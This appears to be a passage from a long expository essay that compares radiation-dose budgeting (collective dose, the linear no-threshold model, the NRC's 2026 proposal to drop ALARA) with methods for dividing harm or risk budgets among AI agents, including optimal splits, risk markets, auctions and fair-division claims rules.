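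Another problem is that collective dose doesn't distinguish tiny doses to many people from much larger doses to a few. If 100 million people each receive 0.001 mSv, the collective dose is 100 person-sieverts, the same as if a thousand workers each receive 100 mSv. At a risk of 5% per sievert, both calculations predict five deaths, and at the NRC's price, both would justify spending $52 million to avoid the dose. Researchers have direct evidence of increased cancer at around the workers' dose. But the 100 million people each receive only about a thirty-fifth of the dose from a flight across the United States, and the prediction for them relies entirely on the assumption that risk stays proportional to dose even at very low doses.

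ICRP warns against this use of collective dose. It regards collective dose as a tool for comparing protective measures, particularly for workers, and considers it inappropriate to calculate cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations. It recommends breaking the sum down by the characteristics of the people exposed, when and where they receive the dose, and how much each receives. A planner can then give less weight to minute or very distant doses and see whether a small group receives most of the rest. IRPA also finds collective dose valuable for workers and of limited use elsewhere.

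### The linear no-threshold dispute

Adding doses together as a measure of harm depends on the linear no-threshold model. Under this model, the extra risk of cancer is proportional to dose, with no level below which it disappears. If person i receives dose E_i and the risk per sievert is k, the expected number of cancers is

Σ k · E_i = k · Σ E_i = k · S.

Under the linear model, the collective dose S is enough to predict the total harm. With any other dose-response curve, the total also depends on how the dose is distributed. Suppose that doses below 10 mSv did no harm. Then 100 person-mSv spread evenly over a hundred people would cause no cancers, while the same amount given to one person might. Adding workers to a job would be a good policy under such a threshold, but it is at best neutral under the linear model. IRPA points out that optimisation at low doses would have no application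 in a threshold model, since there would be no harm left to reduce.

The main human evidence comes from long-term studies of atomic-bomb survivors. According to ICRP, their cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays, which corresponds to 100 mSv for gamma rays. Below that, random variation and small biases increasingly obscure any effect. Cancer is so common that a small increase is hard to detect. If each sievert adds 5 percentage points to the risk of dying of cancer, a dose of 100 mSv would raise an American's lifetime risk from 20% to 20.5%. A simple comparison of two groups would need roughly 100,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. For 10 mSv, it would need about 10 million people in each.

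Wagner and colleagues conclude that the present rules are probably too strict. They report that studies have generally found no statistically significant harm below 100 mSv when people receive the dose slowly, and that populations with high natural radiation in Kerala, India, and Ramsar, Iran, show no conclusive increase in cancer. They add that cells can repair damage, so extrapolating from large sudden doses may overstate the effect of small gradual ones. These findings show that any effect is small, but not that it is zero, because most studies are far too small to detect the increase that the linear model predicts at 10 mSv. Wagner and colleagues also describe the science as unsettled.

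Other evidence favours the linear model. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) notes that large studies of nuclear workers have so far supported a linear link between dose and some cancers, even at low doses. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold is no higher than 10 mSv. Wagner and colleagues propose keeping the American worker limit at 50 mSv a year and abolishing ALARA below it. Even if there were a threshold at 10 mSv, workers could then receive up to five times that dose every year without the operator having any duty to look for reductions.

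Some specialists doubt that doses at the present American limits, 1 mSv for the public and 50 mSv for workers, do any harm. In E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026), Steven Biegalski, who chairs the nuclear engineering programme at the Georgia Institute of Technology, says there is really no evidence that such doses have negative health effects. The NRC accepts that cell biology complicates the assumption that harm rises in a straight line with dose, but it has found no alternative with enough scientific support to write into regulations.

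### The American proposal to drop ALARA

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA. The order held that they "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results", according to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026). It told the agency to consider "determinate" limits instead, meaning fixed numbers with no duty to go lower. In July 2025, the Idaho report recommended ending ALARA, raising the public limit from 1 to 5 mSv a year, and considering a worker limit of 100 mSv in the future. The Department of Energy then removed ALARA from its own rules without a public rulemaking process.

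The NRC's response, released on 1 July 2026, accepts only part of this. It keeps the linear model and the existing dose limits, though it would let operators apply for higher public limits case by case and let workers exceed the annual limit if they stay under a multi-year ceiling. It also rejects a system based solely on fixed limits, because nobody has established a dose below which cancer risk vanishes. But it would delete ALARA from the regulations and replace it with a "graded approach", under which specific duties begin at specific doses. Operators would have to train workers expected to receive more than 1 mSv a year and monitor those expected to receive more than 5 mSv. They would have an accepted reason to decline a further protective measure if it cost more than $5,200 per person-rem and doses stayed within the limits. They could skip the cost-benefit calculation for projected public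 doses below 0.25 mSv a year.

That price test is the textbook version of ALARA. The NRC argues that practice has moved away from it. It says that operators cannot tell when they have done enough, inspectors may enforce the rule inconsistently, and reductions come to seem required just because they are possible. In 2021, the agency refused petitions to remove ALARA, saying that the rule required only reasonable efforts. It still considers that description correct but now believes that clarifying the rule wouldn't change established habits.

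The American Nuclear Society, which represents the profession, has also complained that ALARA often turns into minimization. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied that it saw no technical or practical basis for changing the NRC's use of either ALARA or the linear model, and accused the government of putting political wishes and company profits ahead of evidence. Spending far above the agreed price is evidence that ALARA has drifted toward minimization, but that is a reason to apply the price consistently, not to reject the linear model. The financial case for change is also modest. The NRC's draft analysis puts the savings it could quantify at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry.

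It is hard to predict what operators would do without the rule. The NRC expects existing programmes to satisfy the new requirements, and operators could keep them unchanged. According to McDermott, the agency's chairman foresees little change at large existing reactors and more benefit for companies designing small new ones. Pappas warns that people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. This is more plausible because the constraint on routine discharges would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year, and a facility could propose an even higher one, below the public limit, if reductions were too expensive.

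The public could comment until 31 August 2026. More than 550 people took part in a meeting on 10 August, according to *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026), and the NRC reportedly refused requests for more time. On 27 August, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) still described the change as in preparation. The NRC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. If it has not, ALARA still binds commercial reactors, hospitals and the agency's other licensees, while the Department of Energy has already stopped using it.

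### From doses to agents

A harm budget for AI agents depends on an assumption much like the linear model. An allocator can rarely measure harm directly, so it will usually budget something countable instead, such as requests sent, records opened or money spent. Capping that count caps harm only if each unit does about the same damage, no matter how many units came before it or who caused them.

Harm from AI agents often won't be proportional to their activity. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a minute. Ten agents that send 100 each do no harm, but an eleventh may bring the server down. With a leaked password, the first leak does nearly all the damage, and the tenth adds little. The relationship between activity and harm also determines how the allocator should divide the activity. If ten separate servers each have a threshold, it should spread the requests among them, as a planner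 would spread radiation dose if small doses were harmless. If one leak does most of the damage, it is better to confine risky work to a few passwords than to expose many slightly. Simply adding up requests or leaks would miss these differences.

Dose spreading has a counterpart among AI agents. If the allocator caps each agent separately, a principal can keep every agent under its cap by dividing one job among forty of them. Each new agent may have to open the same files and log in to the same accounts before it can start, so the total harm rises, as it did with forty workers on the repair. A cap on the total prevents that but doesn't account for who suffers the harm. A million dollars of losses could mean a dollar from each of a million customers or the ruin of one small firm. The allocator should therefore break the total down by victim, as ICRP recommends for dose.

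Agents need a separate incentive to stay below the limit. In the example of three agents with a harm budget of 14 units, an equal split allows each agent 4.67 units. Agent 1 gets little value from its last few units, but it will use them all unless it is charged for them. Suppose the allocator keeps the equal split but charges each agent 0.4 units of value per unit of harm. Agent 1 produces √b units of value from b units of harm, so it now stops at about 1.56 units, where its marginal value, 1/(2·√b), falls to 0.4. The other two agents still use their full allocations. Total harm falls from 14 units to 10.9 (22%), while the value produced falls only from 12.96 to 12.05 (7%).

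The British ratchet is a warning against cutting agent 1's next allocation because it left 3.1 units unused. If the allocator cuts it to 1.56, the amount the agent needed, an agent or principal that foresees the cut has a reason to use the whole 4.67, even at the price of 0.4 per unit.

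## Mathematical results on the most useful split

An allocator can improve on the equal split if it knows how much value each agent gets from its units. In the three-agent example, the equal split gives each agent 4.67 of the 14 units. At that point, a small increase is worth about 0.23 per unit to agent 1 and 0.69 to agent 3. Moving one unit from agent 1 to agent 3 raises the total value from 12.96 to 13.38, while the total harm stays at 14. The allocator can keep moving budget until a small increase is worth the same to every agent, after which no further move raises the total value.

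### The condition for the best split

Let v_i(b_i) be the value that agent i produces with b_i units, and let v_i′ be its marginal value, the extra value per unit from a small increase. The allocator wants the largest possible Σ v_i(b_i) while keeping Σ b_i within the budget B. At the best split, there is a number λ such that

v_i′(b_i) = λ for every agent that receives some budget,

v_i′(0) ≤ λ for every agent that receives none.

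If two agents with some budget had different marginal values, moving a little budget from the agent with the lower value to the other would raise the total. Moving a little to an agent that has none but would gain more than λ per unit would also raise it. When all agents have diminishing returns, any split that uses the whole budget and meets the condition is the best one.

In the example, the marginal value is a/(2·√b). Setting it equal to λ gives b = a²/(4λ²), so the allocations are in the proportion 1 : 4 : 9. They add up to 14/(4λ²), which equals the budget of 14 when λ is 0.5.

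| Agent | a | Allocation | Value produced | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 14 | 14 | |

The total value is 8% higher than under the equal split. The allocator could instead keep the value the same and reduce harm, since 12 units divided in these proportions produce the same 12.96 as 14 units divided equally. However, Agent 1's allocation falls from 4.67 units to 1, and the value it produces falls from 2.16 to 1.

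The number λ is the shadow price of the budget, which is roughly the value gained by raising the budget by one unit. A fifteenth unit would raise the best total to 14.49, a gain of about 0.49. If whoever sets the ceiling would give up more than 0.5 of value to avoid a unit of harm, the ceiling is too high. Radiation planners instead fix the price of a person-sievert, which then determines the total dose.

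### Budgets on the probability of any failure

The same condition applies to a ceiling on the probability that any agent fails, as long as the allocator can turn that ceiling into shares that add up. The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, makes this possible. If F_i is the event that agent i fails, then

Pr(at least one F_i) ≤ Σ Pr(F_i).

The probability that at least one agent fails is at most the sum of the agents' individual failure probabilities. That sum equals the average number of failures. The number of failures is at least 1 whenever any agent fails and 0 otherwise, so its average can't be less than the probability that at least one agent fails. This holds however the failures are related. If each agent's failure probability stays within its share, and the shares add up to no more than a ceiling S, the probability that at least one agent fails is therefore at most S.

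The unused part of the budget can be large when there are many agents. If a hundred agents each have a 0.05% chance of failing, their shares add up to a budget of 5%. The chance that at least one fails is 4.88% if the failures are independent, but only 0.05%, a hundredth of the budget, if a single fault makes all hundred fail together.

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, measured how much of the failure budget goes unused in a two-step security system. A language model first classifies network traffic and then identifies the kind of attack. At each step it produces a set of possible answers, and the step fails if the set omits the right one. Each step had a failure budget of 5%, which gave the whole system a ceiling of 10%. Across six models and two datasets, the system failed 7.3% of the time on average. The average was 9.7% on the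 dataset where the two steps' failures were almost uncorrelated, and 4.8% on the other, where the correlation averaged 0.58. Correlation explains only part of the lower figure, because two steps that each failed 5% of the time with that correlation would produce a failure in 7.0% of cases. The steps must also have failed less often than their budgets allowed.

The correlation barely changed when Li used different models for the two steps. On the second dataset, it was 0.509 with different models and 0.513 with the same model. Some inputs were hard for all of the models, so giving each agent a different model may do little to prevent correlated harm.

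An allocator can recover some of the waste by measuring how often agents fail together. For two agents, adding their individual chances of failure and subtracting the chance that both fail gives the exact chance that at least one fails. With three agents, subtracting the joint chance for every pair can underestimate the risk. If three agents always fail together, with a probability of 1%, their individual chances add up to 3%, and subtracting 1% for each of the three pairs leaves zero, although the true risk is 1%. A safe method subtracts the joint chances only for enough pairs to connect the agents in a tree. In this example that means two pairs, which leaves the correct 1%.

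However, finding joint failures takes a lot of data. If two agents fail together once in a thousand runs, an auditor needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In Li's smaller audits, with 109 or 397 test cases, the upper limit that the data could place on the failure rate averaged 12.4%, which is worse than the 10% that the union bound gives without any data on joint failures. With 1,376 or 3,500 cases, it fell to 8.6%. Allocators who budget for rare catastrophes will usually have to rely on the union bound and accept that it wastes some of the budget.

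Correlated failures are also less desirable when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If two agents each fail 5% of the time, a correlation of 0.30, the average in Li's experiments, lowers the chance that at least one fails from 9.75% to 8.3%, but raises the chance that both fail from 0.25% to 1.7%.

### Iterative risk allocation

Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology first divided a risk budget among the moments of a single vehicle's journey. Their 2008 paper, *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, uses the example of a racing driver who wants the fastest route with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Keeping the same distance from the wall everywhere is inefficient because driving close to it on a straight saves no time, so a good driver takes most of the risk at the corner.

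Their algorithm, iterative risk allocation, looks for such a split as follows.

1. Divide the risk budget equally among the moments.
2. Turn each share into a safety margin, which is wider for a smaller share, and plan the best path that stays out of the margins.
3. Find the moments when the path touches the margin. These use their whole share, while the actual risk at the other moments is lower than their share.
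4. Take back part of the unused risk and divide it equally among the moments that touch the margin.
5. Plan again, and stop when the plan no longer improves.

Suppose five moments each get a share of 0.02%, and the car touches its margin only at the corner. The actual risk at each of the other four moments is 0.005%. If the algorithm moves half of their unused risk to the corner, those four shares fall to 0.0125% and the corner's rises to 0.05%. The total is still 0.1%, and the car can now cut the corner more closely.

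No round can make the plan worse, because the old path is still allowed after the algorithm takes back unused risk, and the larger share at the corner only adds options. Ayton and Levine (2016) point out in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, an introduction for students, that the method works with any planner that can find the best path for fixed shares.

But the algorithm may stop before it reaches the best split, because it checks only whether a moment uses up its share, not how much a larger share would be worth. In the three-agent example it would never leave the equal split, because all three agents use their full 4.67 units. It also depends on a single program doing all the planning. If separate agents knew they would lose any unused share, they would have the same incentive to use it up that the British ratchet creates in radiation protection.

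Ono and Williams tested iterative risk allocation on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay as close as possible to the sea floor of Monterey Bay, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. Plans were scored by average height above the sea floor, with lower scores being better. Iterative risk allocation scored 55.2, while an older method with very cautious margins scored 99.3. A third method, which checks plans against random samples, scored 51.1, but its crash risk of 8.5% exceeded the limit, and it took 481 seconds, compared with 4 for iterative risk allocation. Since the best permissible score lies between 51.1 and 55.2, iterative risk allocation was within 10% of it.

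The actual crash risk of its plan was 3.7%, so about a quarter of the budget went unused. *Iterative Risk Allocation*, a second 2008 paper, by Ono and Williams, found an average failure rate of 3.78% on 237 random problems, where 5% was allowed. The union bound probably accounts for much of the unused budget, since a vehicle that is too low at one moment is likely to be too low at the next.

The second paper also proves that splitting the risk is a convex problem if the vehicle's motion is linear, the disturbances follow a normal distribution, the cost is convex, and the risk budget is at most 50%. This means that the problem has diminishing returns and no false peaks where a search could get stuck. Even under these conditions, the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best split. In practice, it took a third of a second on average and found slightly better plans than two standard methods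 that ran for 26 to 31 seconds.

### A market for risk

For several agents, *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement* (Ono and Williams, 2009) replaced the search for unused risk with a price on risk. In its example, two drones fight a forest fire, one dropping water and the other observing. Both work better at low altitude, where they are more likely to crash, and losing either one ends the mission. The operator allows a 0.1% chance of such a loss.

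Let J_i(Δ_i) be the lowest cost that agent i can achieve with a risk share of Δ_i. The aim is to minimize the sum of these costs while keeping Σ Δ_i ≤ S. If risk has a price p, each agent can work out its own best share by minimizing

J_i(Δ_i) + p · Δ_i.

An agent keeps taking more risk until a further unit would save it exactly the price p. Since all agents face the same price, the condition for the best split holds automatically, and it only remains to find the price at which their shares add up to S. A coordinator announces a price, and each agent replies with the amount of risk it wants. The coordinator raises the price if the total is above S, lowers it if the total is below, and repeats this until the total equals S. Economists call this process tâtonnement, French for "groping".

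The three agents with 14 units of harm budget would respond to different prices as follows.

| Price per unit | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 3.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.56 | 6.25 | 14.06 | 21.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 14.00 |

At a price of 0.5, the agents request exactly the 14 units in the budget, so 0.5 is the shadow price. At 1.0, most of the budget would go unused, and at 0.4 the agents request too much. The coordinator only needs to know how much they request at each price, not their plans or the value they produce. It has to trust those answers, which is reasonable for drones on one team.

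If the agents would use less than the whole budget even with no price on risk, the price is zero and the ceiling has no effect. If they can't operate without exceeding the budget, no price can keep them within it, and the operator has to change the mission or the ceiling.

Whether the price settles depends on how the coordinator adjusts it. The simplest rule adds a fixed multiple of the excess demand to the price. In the example, starting from 0.4 with a multiple of 0.01, the price soon settles at 0.5. With a multiple of 0.1, it jumps to 1.19, drops to 0.04 and then rises above 270. Ono and Williams (2009) note in a companion paper, *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, that the simple rule is slow and converges only under restrictive conditions. They instead use Brent's method, a standard way to find where a curve crosses zero. It is fast and certain to converge if total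 demand changes continuously with the price.

In the fire-fighting simulation, the penalty for flying high was a hundred times as large for the water tanker as for the observer. The market gave the tanker 99.2% of the risk and the observer 0.8%. The tanker used 99.9% of its share directly above the fire. The total penalty was within 0.01% of what a central planner achieved.

The market was also faster. With two agents, it took 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 13.9 for central planning and 80.6 for the simple price rule. With eight, the times were 37.5, 318.5 and 797.8 seconds. These averages come from ten random problems of each size and exclude communication delays. The market slows down as agents are added because every round waits for the slowest agent. Williams and Ono (2010), in *Decentralized chance-constrained finite-horizon*, later proved that the method finds exactly the same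 optimum as central planning, and reported that the coordinator typically does less than 0.1% of the computation.

### Later methods, and a case for equal shares

A price works best when agents can take any amount of budget and know how much they will use. In 2023, Gautier, Lacerda and colleagues, in *Multi-Unit Auctions for Allocating Chance-Constrained Resources*, designed an auction for agents that want fixed amounts and may exceed them by accident. Their resources are things like battery power, but harm units could take their place. Each bid states an amount k, the value of the plan that goes with it, and the probability ε that the plan will use more than k. The auctioneer accepts at most one bid from each agent and looks for the combination with the highest total value. The amounts must fit within the budget, and the accepted bids must satisfy

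(1 − ε₁) · (1 − ε₂) · … · (1 − ε_n) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the allowed chance that any agent exceeds its amount. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which standard optimization software can handle.

The formula assumes that the overruns are independent, but dropping this assumption makes little difference. When δ is 5%, the individual probabilities add up to at most 5.13%, so by the union bound the chance of any overrun is also at most 5.13%, however the overruns are related.

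Gautier and colleagues tested the auction on simulated robots that shared a limited number of reliable moves on Mars. An allocator based only on expected use collected the most reward but exceeded the budget in 25 to 50% of runs, although the limit was 5%. The auction respected the limit while keeping nearly as much flexibility, and it handled teams that were too large for an exact joint plan. The auction did less well in an advertising problem with a thousand agents and large budgets. With that many agents, individual deviations from the average mostly cancel out, so methods that plan on averages with a safety margin could use more of the budget.

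Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, choose the agents and divide the risk budget at the same time. They start from a known graph in which each route from start to finish is a sequence of agents that can complete the task. A route's loss is the largest loss that any of its agents causes. For a risk budget α, they look for the route that minimizes the loss level all its agents stay under with probability at least 1 − α. The best split gives each agent a share of the budget equal to its chance of exceeding that loss level, rather than equalizing marginal values.

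The algorithm cuts α into small pieces and works through the graph, recording the best route to each point for every amount of α used. This avoids checking every route, since the number of routes can grow exponentially with the number of agents. In one test with eight agents on the route, the shares of α were 16, 0, 10, 23, 19, 11, 7 and 14%, whereas equal shares would have been 12.5%. With independent losses, enough samples and small enough pieces, the union bound shifts the result by at most α²/2 in probability, or half a percentage point when α is 10%. In artificial tests, the estimates were still reasonable at a correlation of 0.5 but broke down at 1.

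There is also a mathematical argument for equal shares. In August 2026, Li considered a chain of steps in which each step k has at most a probability α_k of failing, given that all earlier steps succeeded. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then at least

(1 − α₁) · (1 − α₂) · … · (1 − α_K).

If the α_k must add up to a fixed budget, this product is largest when they are all equal. With two steps and a budget of 10%, equal shares guarantee a success rate of 90.25%, while shares of 7% and 3% guarantee 90.21%.

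The result assumes a limit on how often each step fails after the earlier steps have succeeded, which is a stronger assumption than the union bound needs. An ordinary guarantee only limits how often a step fails overall, and with only ordinary guarantees, every split of 10% gives the same assurance of 90%. The advantage is also tiny. It concerns a guaranteed minimum rather than the value that the steps produce, so it doesn't conflict with the 1 : 4 : 9 split, which produces more value from the same ceiling.

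Li's experiments offer some support for equal shares in practice. With a total budget of 5%, the two-step system failed 3.3% of the time under an equal split and about 4% when either step had the larger share. With a budget of 10%, the equal split did no better than giving more to the first step.

### When prices fail

Some tasks need a fixed amount of budget and are worthless with less. Suppose one agent's task needs 10 of the 14 units and is worth 12, while two other agents have tasks that need 7 units each and are worth 7.7 each. The best choice is to do the two smaller tasks, for a total of 15.4. But the large task is worth 1.2 per unit and the small ones only 1.1, so at any price low enough for the small tasks, all three agents ask for budget, 24 units in total. At a price between 1.1 and 1.2, only the large task goes ahead, which produces 12 and leaves 4 units idle. An auction like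 the one Gautier and colleagues designed can find the right combination because it compares whole sets of bids, but the calculation is harder and grows with the number of bids.

Prices also fail when returns increase instead of diminishing. Suppose two agents share 10 units and each produces b²/10 from b units. Giving each agent five units satisfies the condition of equal marginal values but produces only 5 in total, which makes it the worst split. Giving everything to one agent produces 10, the most possible. A market can't settle on that split either, because both agents ask for all 10 units at any price below 1 and for nothing at any price above it. AI agents may have increasing returns at first if they need a lot of preparation before they can produce anything useful. Vehicles have a similar problem when they can pass an obstacle on either side. For such cases, Ono and Williams suggest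 searching through the separate options instead of only adjusting a price.

Even with diminishing returns, finding the best split depends on accurate estimates. Errors about value reduce the total fairly little. If the allocator estimates a as 2 for agent 3 when it is really 3, it gives the three agents 1.56, 6.22 and 6.22 units. They produce 13.72, which is 2% below the best total, and the harm is still 14.

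Total harm can exceed the budget if the allocator underestimates the harm an agent causes. Suppose three equally useful agents, with the same square-root returns as before, share a budget of 12 units, and the allocator counts only half the harm that one of them causes. That agent appears to produce more value per unit, so the allocator gives it 6 units and the others 3 each. Its real harm is 12, which brings the total to 18. An equal split would have brought the total to 16. Equalizing marginal values tends to send more of the budget to the agents whose harm the allocator underestimates.

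Estimates that were accurate in testing can become useless when conditions change. Li calibrated the first step of the security system on one dataset and then ran it on traffic from the other. The sets of possible answers missed the right one 100% of the time in all twelve tests, even though one model's best guess was still right in 78% of cases. The union bound still holds, but the failure rates the allocator puts into it are wrong. The operator could have noticed the problem without knowing the right answers, because at least 96% of the sets were empty.

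## Mathematical results on fair splits

The split that produces the most value gives agent 1 only 1 of the 14 units, because agent 1 produces less with each unit than the others. Whether that is unfair depends on whom the agents work for. Agents in these models have no interests of their own, so a small allocation matters only to the person or organisation that wanted the work done. A company that owns all three agents receives all the extra value, but if each agent has a different owner, agent 1's owner gets less so that the others can get more.

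An equal split among agents also favours any principal that owns several of them. If a bank owns agents 1 and 2 and a clinic owns agent 3, the bank gets two thirds of the budget, whereas an equal split between the principals gives each of them 7 units.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, also start from the people behind the agents. They suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which the users' agents spend in auctions for shared resources such as computing power. The result counts as fair if no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. With a single harm budget and nothing else to buy, only an equal split passes this test, since everyone would rather have more. With two budgets, the auction can improve on an equal split. If the bank needs only a budget for data exposure and the clinic only one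 for server load, each can buy all it needs without envying the other. Tomašev and colleagues note that users with more capable agents may still bid more skilfully, and that people without agents have no say.

### Fairness in the three-agent example

If each of the three agents has a different principal, the allocator could maximise the product of the agents' values instead of their sum. Moving a little budget from one agent to another increases the product if it raises the second agent's value by a larger percentage than it lowers the first's. Doubling any agent's budget raises its value by 41%, whatever its a, so an equal split gives the largest product. If agent 3's value grew in proportion to b instead of √b, agent 3 would get 7 units and the others 3.5 each.

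Using the product spares the allocator from having to compare one principal's values with another's. If a principal reported value in cents instead of dollars, the product for every split would be a hundred times larger, so the best split would stay the same.

The allocator could also divide the budget so that every agent produces the same value. Setting a·√b equal to a common value v gives b = v²/a², and the allocations add up to 14 when v is 3.21.

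| Aim | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Largest product | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 12.96 | 2.16 |
| Equal values | 10.29 | 2.57 | 1.14 | 9.62 | 3.21 |

Equalizing the principals' values gives the worst-off principal as much as possible, but it assigns nearly three quarters of the budget to the agent that uses it least well. Moving one unit from agent 1 to agent 3 would lower agent 1's value to its principal by 0.16 and raise agent 3's by 1.18. The rule also gives principals little reason to improve their agents. If agent 3 became twice as productive, its value would double under the equal split of the budget but rise only from 3.21 to 3.31 under this rule, because the allocator would give most of the units agent 3 saved to the other agents.

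Economists call the value lost by requiring fairness the "price of fairness." Here, the equal split loses 7% of the best total, while giving every principal equal value loses 31%. The equal split looks like the better compromise unless there is a strong reason to guarantee every principal the same result.

### When claims exceed the budget

An allocator often knows how much budget an agent's tasks would need but not how much value the agent produces. *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (O'Neill 1980; journal version 1982) gave the standard model for dividing something when people's claims add up to more than there is. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson 2014) surveys the many rules that economists have studied since. Each rule hands out the whole amount and gives each person between zero and their full claim.

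The usual example is a bankrupt firm that can't repay its creditors, but the model also fits ceilings on harm. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the world's remaining carbon budget, with countries' projected emissions as the claims. However, a creditor is owed the money it lent, whereas a principal isn't owed a larger share of the harm budget just because its agent has riskier tasks. Somebody has to decide which claims are legitimate before any of these rules can be fair. The examples below assume all claims are true, although inflating a claim can bring a larger award.

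Suppose the three agents' tasks need 6, 12 and 24 units, 42 in total, and the budget is still 14. The last column shows what the agents would produce with their awards.

| Rule | Principle | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Everyone gets the same fraction of their claim | 2 | 4 | 8 | 13.90 |
| Equal awards | Everyone gets the same amount, up to their claim | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 12.96 |
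| Talmud | Equal awards up to half of each claim, then equal losses on the other half | 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 13.46 |
| Random arrival | The average result of meeting claims in full, first come, first served, over all orders | 2.33 | 5.33 | 6.33 | 13.70 |
| Equal losses | Everyone falls short by the same amount, but nobody gets less than zero | 0 | 1 | 13 | 12.82 |

The proportional rule does best here only because the agents with the largest claims also use the budget best. If the claims were 24, 12 and 6, it would produce just 11.07.

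The Talmud rule comes from a puzzle in ancient Jewish law about a man who dies owing his three widows 100, 200 and 300. The Talmud divides an estate of 100 equally and an estate of 300 proportionally, into 50, 100 and 150. But it divides an estate of 200 into 50, 75 and 75, which is neither equal nor proportional. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, showed that one principle produces all three results: when two people dispute something, each concedes whatever they don't claim, and they share the contested part equally.

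The same principle explains the awards of 3, 5.5 and 5.5. Agents 1 and 2 receive 8.5 units together. Agent 1 claims only 6, so it concedes 2.5 to agent 2, and they split the contested 6 equally. Agent 1 therefore gets 3 units and agent 2 gets 5.5. Agents 2 and 3 receive 11 units together, and each claims more than that, so they get 5.5 each. The Talmud rule is the only one under which every pair of claimants divides its combined award in this way.

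All five rules give equal awards to equal claims, and none reduces an agent's award when its claim or the budget grows. Under random arrival, if agent 1 leaves the fleet with its 2.33 units, the other two have 11.67 between them, and applying the rule again would give them 5.83 each instead of 5.33 and 6.33. Under the other four rules, the remaining agents' awards would stay the same.

An allocator that releases the budget in instalments needs a rule that gives the same result as dividing the whole budget at once. Suppose it adds 16 units to the first 14. Under the Talmud rule, agent 1 gets 3 units if the allocator divides all 30 at once, but 4.5 if it divides the first 14 and then divides the other 16 according to the remaining claims. The proportional rule gives agent 1 4.29 units either way.

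Equal awards, like the equal split, can reward a principal for replacing one agent with two. Equal losses creates an incentive to merge agents instead. If agents 1 and 2 merge their claims into one of 18, they get 4 units together instead of 1. Under the proportional rule, neither splitting nor merging changes the combined award. O'Neill proved that it is the only rule with this property among those that meet a few basic conditions, such as treating all claimants alike, as Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026) recount in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*.

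### Newcomers and past use

Suppose a fourth agent arrives with a claim of 6 and the budget stays at 14. It gets 3.5 units under equal awards, 3 under the Talmud rule, 2.17 under random arrival, 1.75 under the proportional rule and nothing under equal losses. Its proportional award also shrinks as other agents' claims grow. If agent 3's tasks needed 240 units instead of 24, that award would fall to 0.32, while the fourth agent would still get 3.5 under equal awards and 3 under the Talmud rule.

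Thomson describes a guarantee that rules out such results. With n agents, each gets at least 1/n of its claim, or 1/n of the budget if its claim is larger than the budget. The newcomer would get at least 1.5 units. Equal awards, the Talmud rule and random arrival always meet this guarantee, but the proportional rule and equal losses don't always.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose a compromise that first gives every agent the same floor, capped at its claim, then divides the rest in proportion to the unmet part of each claim. With a floor of 3 units, the original three agents get 3.45, 4.36 and 6.18. When the newcomer arrives, it gets 3.17. If a fifth agent claimed at least 3 units, the floors would total 15 units, so the allocator would have to lower them to 2.8 and the rule would become equal awards.

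A rule that protects small claims helps newcomers, but it equally helps a principal that disguises one large agent as several small ones. If the allocator can't tell which agents belong to the same principal, the proportional rule is safer, even though it does less for real newcomers.

Some allocators base shares on past use. Records of past use are easier to check than forecasts of need, and this method lets principals that have built their operations around a certain allocation continue their work. But it also rewards the agents that caused the most harm and, like the British ratchet, gives agents a reason to use up their allocations.

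Basing claims on past use is worst for newcomers. An agent with no history has a claim of zero, and no rule gives an agent more than its claim, so it gets nothing even under equal awards or the guaranteed floor. An allocator that relies on past use has to give newcomers a claim on some other basis or keep a reserve for them, as radiation regulators do. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues note that fishing and dairy quotas often secure a survival amount for each producer before dividing the rest by capacity or past production.

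An allocator can also use past allocations to favour agents that went short. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Historical claims problems*, add each agent's past shortfalls to its present claim, apply an ordinary rule, and ensure that no agent gets more than its present claim. Suppose the allocator used equal losses last time, which left the three agents 6, 11 and 11 units short. If they make the same claims again, their adjusted claims are 12, 23 and 35. The proportional rule then gives them 2.4, 4.6 and 7 units instead of 2, 4 and 8.

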